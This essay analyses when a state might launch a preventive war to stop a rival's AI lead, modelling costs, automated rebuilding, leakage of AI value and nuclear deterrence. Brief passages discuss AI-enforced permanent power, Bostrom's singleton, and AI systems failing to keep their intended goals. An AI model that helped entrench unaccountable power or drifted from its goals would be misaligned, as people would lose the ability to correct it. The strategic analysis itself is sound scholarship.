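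## Adjusting for automated forces and fast rebuilding

AI could lower the fixed cost of war, c, in two ways. Machines could do the fighting, sparing the soldiers whose deaths now make governments cautious, and automated industry could quickly replace what the war destroyed. Either change would make an attack worthwhile at a lower V. With w at 0.5, s at 0.1 and d at 0.3, attacking is worthwhile once V exceeds 4c. If a leader fears the political consequences of casualties enough to set c at 10, the future must be worth more than 40 times the present to justify an attack. If machines reduce c to 1, that threshold falls to 4. A leader who expects a V of 20 would then switch from waiting to attacking, but one who expects a V of 1,000 would attack in either case.

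### Whether fewer casualties make war easier to start

*Armed UAV in conflict escalation and inter state crisis* (2023), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they seem less risky to the state that sends them. Surveys give this worry some support. Walsh and Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) found that Americans prefer drone strikes to operations with ground troops. AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts* reports a survey by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in which almost 70 percent of respondents were willing to send drones into contested territory, while fewer would have sent crewed aircraft.

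But people may favor drones for reasons other than saving soldiers' lives. Leaders may choose drones for missions that would be especially dangerous on the ground, so survey respondents may take the use of drones as a sign of such a mission. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) removed this clue in three experiments by telling participants that the weather had determined whether the attack used drones or ground troops. Participants then supported both kinds of attack equally.

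*Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany about retaliation for an imaginary terrorist attack. Respondents in all three countries preferred drone strikes to traditional operations. Reminding them that drones protect service members made no significant difference, perhaps because they already knew this, but ethical and moral objections to drones reduced support.

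These results weaken the claim that voters will back a war simply because none of their own soldiers will die. They don't refute it for a preventive war between great powers, which could kill far more soldiers than a raid on terrorists. But automation would prevent only some of the harm from such a war. Robots at the front would not protect civilians from missiles, and a war over Taiwan would disrupt trade whoever did the fighting.

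### Restraint after the loss of a machine

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, argues from such cases that drones may make governments quicker to use force but slower to escalate, because losing a machine provokes less anger and less pressure to hit back.

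To test this, Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. The scenarios were identical except that four teams lost a Predator drone and three lost a plane with a crew of four. None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, and one of them agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost the crewed plane recommended strikes.

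Seven games are too few for statistical tests, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. But the drone teams in the wargames still proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. Another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggested that leaders who expect little retaliation may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones.

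This restraint could stop a clash between patrols from growing into a war, but it doesn't address the commitment problem. The restraint also depends on the machine being easy to replace. One player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", and few officials would describe their country's AI data centers that way. If states do retaliate less when nobody dies, preventive attacks could become more tempting, because a government that could disable a rival's data centers without killing the staff would expect a weaker response and therefore a lower c.

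### Cheaper weapons and the cost of a whole war

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a study from the research organization RAND, Burdette and colleagues (2026) examine four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives RAND's example of how quantity could beat quality.

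The example uses the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition in which every unit can fire at every enemy unit. A force's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. If 300 advanced jets are each nine times as lethal as a simple drone, their strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. A force of 950 simple drones has a strength of 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. ScienceBlog reports that a robotic fighter might cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20. If the advanced jets cost as much as J-20s, the drone force would cost about a third less than the jet force.

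War may stay expensive even if drones become cheap, because both sides can buy them. If states set their arms spending by the value at stake, as in McBride and Skaperdas's model, they will respond to lower prices by buying more drones rather than spending less.

RAND's conclusions about hiding and cyber defense are also reasons for an attacker to doubt that it would win quickly. AI could coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements so well that even a much better-equipped enemy could not tell which targets were real. It could also help cyber defenders write software with fewer flaws, though the AI systems would be new targets. RAND expects command to change less, because local units will still know things that headquarters does not.

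Armies still rely heavily on people. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) argues that large numbers of cheap, expendable machines could help the United States defeat a bigger force, but that the US Department of War faces several obstacles to fielding them. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI to analyze intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes. Using AI for these tasks can speed up a bombing campaign without replacing the crews.

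### How bombed countries recovered

A war's physical damage can be less lasting than it looks. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein 2002) studies 303 Japanese cities before and after the Second World War. Allied bombers attacked 66 cities, killing 300,000 people and destroying almost half of the buildings and two-thirds of productive capacity. The typical city regained its former share of Japan's population within 15 to 20 years. The atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of Hiroshima's residents, but the city still returned to its prewar growth trend, though it took a little longer than most. *The economic dynamics of city structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi 2024) finds that Hiroshima's internal structure recovered within five years.

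Davis and Weinstein compare the sizes of cities with one another, so their measure would not show whether the war had made all of Japan permanently poorer.

*The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) covers living standards as well as population. About 70 percent of the American bombs and other munitions fell on a tenth of the 584 districts in the study. In Quang Tri province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing. The heaviest bombing took place near the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam that foreign powers had drawn in 1954. Since the most heavily bombed districts might have been unusual in other ways, Miguel and Roland used distance from this border to help isolate the effect of the bombs.

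Consumption in the heavily bombed districts was still somewhat lower in 1992–93, but Miguel and Roland found no lasting harm to consumption, poverty rates, electricity supply, literacy or population density by 2002. Their *Corrigendum* (2023) fixed an error that had placed the districts about two degrees too far north, and the findings barely changed.

The method compares districts within Vietnam, so it misses any damage that the whole country shared. In 2005, income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand. Miguel and Roland consider this gap suggestive but note that the two countries differed in many other ways. They also find signs that extra state investment helped the bombed districts recover, and a government could not give every district extra investment if the whole country were in ruins.

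Some places recovered less well. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that cities in West Germany regained their populations much as Japan's did, but East Germany followed a different path. *Apocalypse Laos* (Riaño and Valencia 2021) describes a devastating legacy from the bombing of Laos between 1964 and 1975. Even the successful recoveries are an imperfect guide to a global war, because bombers left about 80 percent of the Japanese cities in the study virtually untouched and Japan could trade with countries that the war had not damaged.

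### Rebuilding at a one-year doubling time

Automated industry could recover faster than any of these countries because robots could build more robots. *The industrial explosion*, by researchers at Forethought, describes industrial growth in three stages. AI first directs human workers, which could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and their factories could duplicate themselves about once a year with current physical technology. In the last stage, microscopic machines build almost any design that physics allows.

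*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on US industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *When will AI transform the physical world?* (Davidson and MacAskill) discusses the case for doubling every week and the limits that natural resources might impose.

If a war destroys 30 percent of an economy, the economy has to grow by about 43 percent to regain its former size. At 3 percent growth a year, this takes ln(1/0.7)/ln(1.03), or about 12 years. If output doubles every year, it takes log₂(1/0.7) years, or about half a year.

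| Share of the economy destroyed | Recovery at 3% annual growth | Recovery at a one-year doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 years | 2 months |
| 30% | 12 years | 6 months |
| 50% | 23 years | 1 year |
| 90% | 78 years | 3.3 years |
| 99% | 156 years | 6.6 years |

After a 30 percent loss, an economy growing at 3 percent a year has a total shortfall of about 1.9 years of prewar output before it regains its prewar size. If the economy doubles every year instead, the shortfall is only about one month of prewar output, which makes c much smaller.

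The economy would still be smaller than without the war. If it would otherwise have doubled every year, it remains 30 percent smaller, or about six months behind, until growth slows. This delay belongs in d, but the loss is small. In a rich future lasting 100 years, a six-month delay removes about 0.5 percent of the total value, compared with 12 percent for a 12-year delay. Faster rebuilding therefore lowers both c and d when delay is the only damage to the future.

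The figures for 3 percent growth are probably too pessimistic, because damaged economies often grow unusually fast while they catch up. The one-year figures may be too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that robot production now doubles about every three years and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. If the whole economy doubled at that rate, replacing a 30 percent loss would take about a year and a half. The supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gear used in robot joints, currently limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year. This limit is about 30 times what factories now make, but a war could destroy the few plants that supply such parts.

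### Losses that machines cannot replace

If a war would probably end in extinction or permanent collapse, lowering c does not make it worthwhile. In the earlier example of a war that destroys 85 percent of a future worth 1,000, suppose c falls from 1 to zero, so that no soldiers or buildings are lost. The value of attacking rises only from 74 to 75, which is still less than the 100 from waiting.

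Fast rebuilding might prevent some collapses from becoming permanent. If one-thousandth of an automated economy survived and doubled every year, it would regain its full size in about ten years. But the surviving part would need to include everything required to make more robots, from mines and power plants to chip factories. People would also have to survive to benefit from the recovery.

Fast rebuilding would not make permanent subjection any easier to repair. If the attacker lost and the victor ruled it forever as a dictatorship, the victor would control the rebuilt factories and the new wealth, so the attacker's w would remain low.

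### Who gets to fight the cheap war

A preventive attack has to come before the rival becomes dominant, which may be before automated armies or factories exist. In that case, the attacker would have to fight with human soldiers and accept the casualties, though it could still hope to rebuild quickly later. If the economy grew by 3 percent a year for five years after the war and then began to double annually, replacing a 30 percent loss would take 5.3 years, instead of 12 with steady 3 percent growth. But a war over AI would probably damage chip plants and data centers, which could delay the automation that the attacker was counting on.

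If the stronger state might have automated forces by the time of a later war, the weaker state could have more reason to attack now. Suppose the future is worth 20 (V), a war now would destroy 85 percent of it, and fighting would cost the weaker state 1 (c). If the weaker state's chance of winning now (w) is 0.5, attacking is worth 0.5. Its rival will later be certain to win, but conquest would cost the rival 2, so the rival might concede up to 2 to avoid fighting, and the weaker state should wait. If automated forces reduced the cost of conquest to 0.2, the rival would concede at most 0.2, and the weaker state would do better by attacking at once, even though war today would be as costly and destructive as before.

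Automation could also strengthen the weaker state's defenses. If cheap drones and decoys doubled the cost of conquest to 4, the rival might concede up to 4, and waiting would be worth eight times as much as attacking.

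## Estimating how much of AI's value a leader could keep

A dominated state may end up with more than its rival chooses to concede, because the rival may be unable to keep all of AI's value. Other countries can copy the leader's technology, or buy AI services for much less than those services are worth to them. This raises s. It can also lower w, since an attacker that won the lead would have the same trouble keeping the value.

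On the economic side, s is roughly the fraction of the world's future output that a state would produce, multiplied by the fraction of that output it would keep after paying the leader. Suppose a state would produce a third of the world's output using the leader's AI. If the leader could charge 85 percent of that output for access, s would be 0.05. If competition brought the charge down to 10 percent, s would be 0.3. This assumes that the leader doesn't collect more by force, which depends on the military questions in the next section.

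### Copying, open models and falling costs

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes several ways to copy a leader's AI. A follower can train its own models on the outputs of the leader's models, send spies, hack into companies, or take apart the chips and robots it buys. The leader's public announcements can also help followers. When OpenAI presented its o1 model, it published a graph of how performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer, which Forethought thinks made similar models much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them.

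Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. According to DW, Chinese companies, which have limited access to the best chips, have released dozens of these open-weight models built on "good enough" technology.

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. The lag is longer on some measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and the UK's AI institute found four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Another Epoch AI analysis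 found that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Some of these figures may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. A company that keeps its best model internal could also be further ahead than comparisons of released models show.

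How much a follower loses by being seven months behind depends on how fast the economy grows. Suppose two economies follow the same path, one of them seven months behind. If output grows by 3 percent a year, the follower has 49.6 percent of their combined output. If output doubles every year, the follower has 40 percent, and if it doubles every month, less than 1 percent. But if growth eventually levels off, the follower reaches the same level seven months later and loses only about 0.6 percent of a rich future lasting 100 years. A short lag therefore causes a very large loss only if the leader can use those months to keep the follower from ever catching up.

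Followers also gain because an AI capability usually becomes cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware improves, algorithms need less computing power, and knowledge spreads. Sytsma's RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) models how this affects efforts to keep dangerous capabilities away from untrustworthy actors. In the model, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors want the capability than the authorities are willing to allow, and stopping them all may eventually take more effort than the authorities can sustain.

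In an invented example, 100 groups want a capability, and the values they place on it are spread evenly between zero and $100 million. If it costs $80 million, about 20 groups would pay for it. If the cost halves every year, about 60 would pay after one year and 80 after two. Authorities able to stop only 50 groups would lose control within the first year. Export controls that doubled the cost would delay this by exactly one year. Sytsma concludes that such controls delay a capability's spread but may not contain it permanently, even if governments never relax them.

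A rival great power makes the same comparison, but it values advanced AI so highly that it would probably be among the first to pay, and higher costs alone are unlikely to deter it. A shortage of something it cannot buy at any price, such as the most advanced chips, could hold it back for longer. Sytsma expects that the other inputs needed to cause harm with an AI capability will stay scarce after the models have spread. The same may be true of the inputs needed to benefit from it, since a state that copies a model still needs electricity, factories and robots to get rich with it.

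Cheaper computing also helps the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more actors reach a given level of capability, from a performance effect, which lets each actor do more with its budget. Followers can therefore keep getting better models without closing the gap. Those better models would still raise s if most of AI's value came from uses such as medicine and education, where last year's model may be nearly as good as this year's. They would help followers much less in a contest such as cyberwarfare, where the side with the better model may win.

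### What users pay

Someone who pays $20 a month for a service worth $200 to them keeps $180 of its value. Economists call that $180 consumer surplus, and it can account for most of the value of an invention. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that, between 1948 and 2001, American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

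If a leading country kept only 2 percent of the value its AI created abroad, the state in the opening example would have an s of almost a third. But Nordhaus's figure describes companies, and many of the consumers who benefited lived in the same country as the innovators. It also comes from an economy in which competitors could usually imitate a new product and drive down its price. A government that controlled the only superintelligence could set a much higher price, or refuse to sell.

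In Forethought's example of a German factory, how much of AI's value the leader keeps depends on competition among AI companies. American AI systems might direct German workers in building robots with existing German machines. A single American AI company could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gain, but if several companies competed for the work, the factory's owners might keep most of it. In either case, the robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots.

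Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries well prepared for AI accidents and misuse could end up with larger net gains than the country that won the initial race to build AI.

A follower has reason to discount value that the leader can take back. A government can cut off access to a closed model overnight, but it can't recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded. Lawfare reports that a US Commerce Department ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 damaged trust among AI users around the world, even though the department later reversed it. The American defense contractor Palantir has since advised customers to use open-weight models so that they can "control their fate". The article disputes the assumption that the United States can capture most of AI's economic gains by denying its best models to rivals. If customers respond by switching to open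 models, such a policy could cost American companies revenue without keeping much value from other countries.

### How a leader could keep more

The leader is most likely to keep AI's value if it controls something others can't copy. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, find that a few companies hold much of the market for chips, data centers and advanced models. They think American strength in computing gives the United States considerable influence over where AI capabilities develop. But they are unsure whether "good enough" AI will take a large part of the market, which would make it harder for leading model companies to charge high prices.

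A company could also stop selling access to its best model and use it internally, for example to design drugs or run its own businesses. Competitors could no longer learn from the model's outputs, and the company would earn money from finished products instead of access fees. Gertz and Kilcrease list internal use as one of the four main markets for AI and warn that it could make companies less transparent.

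The most valuable internal use may be AI research itself. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that the American lead may be widening because companies use AI to speed up work on their next models. Automated research might also be harder to spy on. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that once AI systems replace human researchers, no human will know the important secrets or be able to leak them. Hackers could still steal them, though the commenter expects the leader's AI to make this much harder.

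Forethought's essay asks whether a country with such a lead could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. But once robots can build more robots, an economy's growth may speed up as it gets larger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is always k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

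Suppose a leader starts with 0.6 of the world's output and its rival with 0.4, and they neither trade nor copy each other:

| Leader's output | Rival's output | Rival's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% |
| 6 | 1.0 | 14% |
| 60 | 1.18 | 1.9% |
| 600 | 1.20 | 0.2% |

The rival gets about three times richer but still ends up with almost none of the total. A state in this position keeps a nearly fixed amount if it is dominated, rather than a share of V. In the earlier calculations, a richer future made an attack more attractive when this was true.

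In the equation, the leader's output eventually becomes infinite. Real growth would reach physical limits first, and the rival might then catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming most of the resources in space, but is unsure whether a modest economic lead would be enough to claim them.

Trade also makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. If a country produces less than half of the world's output, the others can trade with one another and grow faster than it. Forethought thinks the United States could pass half after developing AGI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share from about 25 percent to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. A leader that stopped trading would lose access to essential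 foreign products, including the machines that make advanced chips. Forethought thinks it might accept this loss if its economy could recover within months or weeks.

Forethought thinks the most serious objection is that other countries could copy the leader. To prevent this, the leader would have to stop its companies from selling abroad, which would cost them money and make the whole world poorer, including the leader. Most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries, so companies would have strong reasons to resist. Forethought tentatively concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to prevent copying. The most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*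 (2026) is more doubtful that a leading power could turn an AI advantage into dominance, partly because that power would still depend on foreign resources.

A state that would be outside such a trading bloc should therefore use a lower s than one inside it. Under a determined American-led effort, China might reasonably fear an s near zero, while Germany could expect to share in the growth.

### Whether an attacker could seize the value

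Political scientists disagree about whether conquering a modern economy is profitable. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman argued that it can be if the conqueror is ruthless enough. Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from occupied Western Europe, where most people kept working. Modern economies produce a large surplus to take, and their factories and railways are easy to control. Stephen Brooks countered in his work on the globalization of production that this no longer holds for the most advanced economies. Their companies depend on suppliers in many countries, so a conqueror would capture only part of a supply chain. Occupation would also frighten away foreign investors and discourage innovation.

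Data centers fit parts of both arguments. They cannot move, and a small staff can run them, so an occupier might keep one working much as Germany kept French factories working. But the occupier would need electricity and replacement chips, which other countries could refuse to supply. The defenders could also destroy the equipment as they retreated. If the attack wrecks the data centers, the lost output belongs in d, and the attacker cannot also count it in w.

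Model weights are easier to take, but they give little reason to invade because a thief can copy them over a network. Stealing them would help a follower catch up, but its rival would still have the original and could keep advancing. The copy would also lose much of its value quickly if open models remain four to eight months behind, since anyone could download something similar within that time.

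The need for expertise supports Brooks's argument, because researchers can flee before an occupation or work badly under one, and a guard would find it harder to notice a lack of effort in a researcher than in a miner. But as AI takes over research, most of a country's expertise could become software running on chips. A conqueror who captured both would have less need for willing experts, so conquest could become more profitable than it is today. The defenders could still delete the software, and an occupier might not trust AI systems that its enemy had trained.

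An attacker that expects to seize nothing might still attack to protect its own share of the future. How much it could seize affects how far w rises above that share.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Research on civil war gives some evidence about which kinds of wealth people fight over. The economists Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas studied violence in more than 950 Colombian municipalities between 1988 and 2005, during a long war among guerrillas, paramilitaries and the government. They compared violence in places that produced a lot of coffee or oil with violence in places that did not, as world prices for the two goods rose and fell.

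Coffee prices fell by 68 percent between 1997 and 2003. As a result, coffee-growing municipalities had 18 percent more guerrilla attacks, 31 percent more paramilitary attacks and 14 percent more war deaths than other areas. Wages and working hours also fell there, so people had less to lose by joining an armed group. Satellite data showed no extra coca planting in the coffee areas, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that farmers switched to coca and drew in drug traffickers.

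Oil had the opposite effect. Its price rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks in oil-producing municipalities rose by an additional 14 percent. Oil production needs few workers, so the boom gave armed groups more to steal without offering many people better jobs. Local governments collected more oil revenue, and kidnappings of politicians and other leaders increased. Dube and Vargas found that coal and gold resembled oil, while sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco resembled coffee.

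Studies of other countries broadly agree. In *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020) combined the results of 46 natural experiments that used changes in world prices. On average, price rises had no effect on conflict. But higher oil prices increased it, and higher farm prices reduced it, although the farm result loses statistical significance when the analysis allows the true effect to differ between studies. In one study they discuss, higher banana prices worsened conflict only where large plantations grew the crop, so how a commodity is produced may matter more than which commodity it is.

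AI wealth resembles oil in some ways. Data centers need enormous investment but few workers, and a government could tax a handful of data centers instead of millions of people. If AI replaces human labor, people may also lose the wages that give them a reason to avoid war. But an armed group can sell stolen oil, while a captured data center is of little use without power, chips and technical skill. Blair and colleagues call a commodity "lootable" if it has a high value for its weight, needs few specialized inputs and is hard to defend. Model weights easily meet the first criterion but not the second, because they need advanced chips to run.

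AI wealth that spreads through cheap services and locally owned businesses would be more like coffee. A war would interrupt income that many people depend on, and an invader would struggle to collect that income. Leakage therefore discourages attack both by raising what a state can get in peace and by making the remaining wealth harder to seize.

The Colombian results are good evidence that the two incentives exist, but they don't show how strongly either would affect a government choosing whether to start a war over AI. Colombian armed groups recruited people who might otherwise have worked on farms, whereas a great power already has an army. Blair and colleagues also exclude disputes between states from their analysis.

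### What leakage does to the case for attacking

Return to the state whose s could be either 0.05 or 0.3. Suppose it has an even chance of winning a war against its only rival, and whichever side loses gets the same share that a dominated state would get. Without much leakage, the winner keeps 0.95 of the surviving future and the loser gets 0.05, so w is 0.5. With more leakage, the winner keeps 0.7 and the loser gets 0.3, and w is still 0.5. Only s has changed. With a fixed cost of 1, the basic test gives:

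| Share if dominated (s) | Destruction above which attacking never pays | Value of V above which attacking pays, if war destroys 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 6.7 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 20 |

Leakage makes an attack much less attractive but does not always rule it out. If V is 1,000 and war destroys 30 percent of it, attacking is worth 349. Waiting is worth 50 when s is 0.05 and 300 when s is 0.3, so the net gain from attacking falls from 299 to 49, but a leader who values resources linearly would still attack.

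That leader would wait if losing the war also meant losing access to the leaked value. A victorious rival might cut off trade and seize the loser's chips, leaving it with nothing. The attacker then has an even chance of ending up with 0.7 or zero, so w is 0.35 and attacking is worth 244, less than the 300 from waiting. No increase in V would change the decision, and attacking could be better than waiting only if the war destroyed less than about 14 percent of the future. Without much leakage, the same treatment of the loser would lower w only to 0.475, and attacking could be better even if the war destroyed up to 89 percent of the future.

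Leakage also matters under logarithmic utility. In the earlier example, a successful attack secured half of the future and a failed one left the attacker with a tenth of what it has today. With V at 1,000, increasing s from 0.05 to 0.3 raises the chance of success needed to justify an attack from 75 percent to 94 percent.

A state should use the higher s only if it expects the leakage to last. If it thinks there is an even chance that the leader will later stop the leakage and push the state's share back down to 0.05, its expected s is 0.175. With w at 0.5, an attack could then leave the state better off even if the war destroyed up to 65 percent of the future's value, compared with 40 percent if the state were sure the leakage would last.

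## Judging whether an AI lead would be permanent

A state that expects to be dominated for ten years has less reason to attack than one that expects to be dominated forever. The basic test has so far assumed that a dominated state receives the share s of everything from then on, which is realistic only if an AI lead would be both decisive and lasting.

### The now-or-never argument

A leader may see a preventive attack as the country's last chance. The rival will soon gain a decisive lead, the lead will last, and nobody will be able to reverse it later, but an attack today can still prevent it. The country must therefore attack now or accept domination forever. Dropping any of these premises breaks the argument in a different place:

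| If this is false | What follows |
|---|---|
| The rival will soon gain a decisive lead | There is no domination to prevent, or there is time to watch before deciding |
| The lead will last | Domination is temporary, and enduring it may be better than a war |
| Nobody could reverse the lead later | The state can still act later, so the choice is not "now or never" |
| An attack today would prevent the lead | The state suffers both the war and the domination |

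A lead can last without being irreversible. A rival might stay ahead for centuries if nobody challenged it, even though the weaker state always had enough nuclear weapons to do so.

The premises imply only that a state will lose its chance to attack, so attacking may still be a mistake even if they are all true. If the state would receive 40 percent of the future under permanent domination, and an expected 35 percent by attacking, it should accept domination.

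### How a lead could last forever

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a project with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to suppress its competitors and form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar view, in which a leader that passes a certain point can keep or even widen its lead indefinitely.

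Past rulers could not make their power permanent. They died, they could not choose their successors' values, and rebels, foreign armies or new inventions could bring down what they had built. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that AI could remove these limits within decades. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in one slot.

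In MacAskill's main example, a dominant state writes a constitution and trains an AI to enforce it. The state designs its police and military robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't. It keeps copies of the AI in several places so no single accident can destroy it. As later AI systems learn and change, the state reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to the US Supreme Court being able to summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

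The scheme works only if AI systems reliably keep the goals their makers give them. Existing training methods sometimes fail to ensure this, as Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals. The dominant state would also have to want its lead to be permanent. MacAskill accepts that a global dictator might later give up power, but thinks the sort of person who becomes one is less likely to do so.

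A distribution of resources could also become permanent without a world ruler. If new technology made defense much easier than attack, each state could indefinitely keep whatever it held at that moment. MacAskill thinks this is more likely than not for star systems. If the first state to arrive could keep them, a country that led for only a few decades could end up with most of the resources in space. The same defensive advantage would protect the weaker state's territory, so that state could be secure and still receive only a tiny fraction of the future's wealth.

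### Disarming a nuclear rival

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a decisive lead over a great power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it undermined rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three broad ways to undermine that ability. The leader could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defenses strong enough to stop a retaliatory strike.

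Any of these would have to work almost perfectly because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation, because each British submarine carries a sealed letter that may order its commander to strike back if an attack has destroyed the country.

Suppose a rival has 100 launchers, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95 percent, it would need about a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each one. In reality the chances would not be independent, since one good deception could save many launchers. The attacker also could not measure its chances by rehearsing the attack on the real targets.

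Fearon makes this lack of testing central to *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that no AI, however capable, could reliably estimate the odds of success for an untested operation with thousands of uncertain steps. The weaker state could also respond by isolating its control systems from outside networks, adding decoys, moving its forces at random, or finding ways to deliver weapons that missile defenses would not stop. None of these measures requires matching the leader's AI. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but he regards that as a much larger problem than nuclear deterrence.

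North Korea is the essay's example of how little wealth and size matter once deterrence holds. It has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions because the side willing to run the greater risk can win even if it is weaker. A state defending its existence will usually accept more risk than one trying to expand. Fearon therefore thinks a decisive military lead is too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or a preventive attack.

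Patell and Guest report that a forthcoming paper by Coates similarly finds that technical conditions make it unlikely that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage by being the only one with powerful AI.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the opposing case. It argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the arms race. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the side building interceptors would win. The lagging state could expand its arsenal, but the leader could counter each addition for less than the lagging state had spent on it.

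This example requires the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The rival's costs would probably fall too, since it would have its own AI, even if that AI was some months behind. The argument is stronger for surveillance, where one satellite network might expose many launchers, but decoys are cheap as well.

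### Temporary openings and partial advantages

How long an AI lead lasts depends largely on whether AI improves faster than the weaker state can adapt. If it does, Winter-Levy expects temporary windows in which deterrence is weak. For part of the Cold War, the US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines, which is some precedent for such a window. A rival would see a large network of sensors or interceptors being built and have time to respond, but it might not detect improvements in how the leading state analyzes intelligence it already collects.

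A temporary lead could still have permanent effects if the leader used it to disarm its rival. The leader would then also have a now-or-never argument. But the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to leaders' belief that the public would not tolerate a first strike. Bostrom discusses the same episode in *Superintelligence* and suggests that an AI with such an advantage might lack the doubts and internal divisions that restrain human governments. His point is weaker if a human government still gives the orders.

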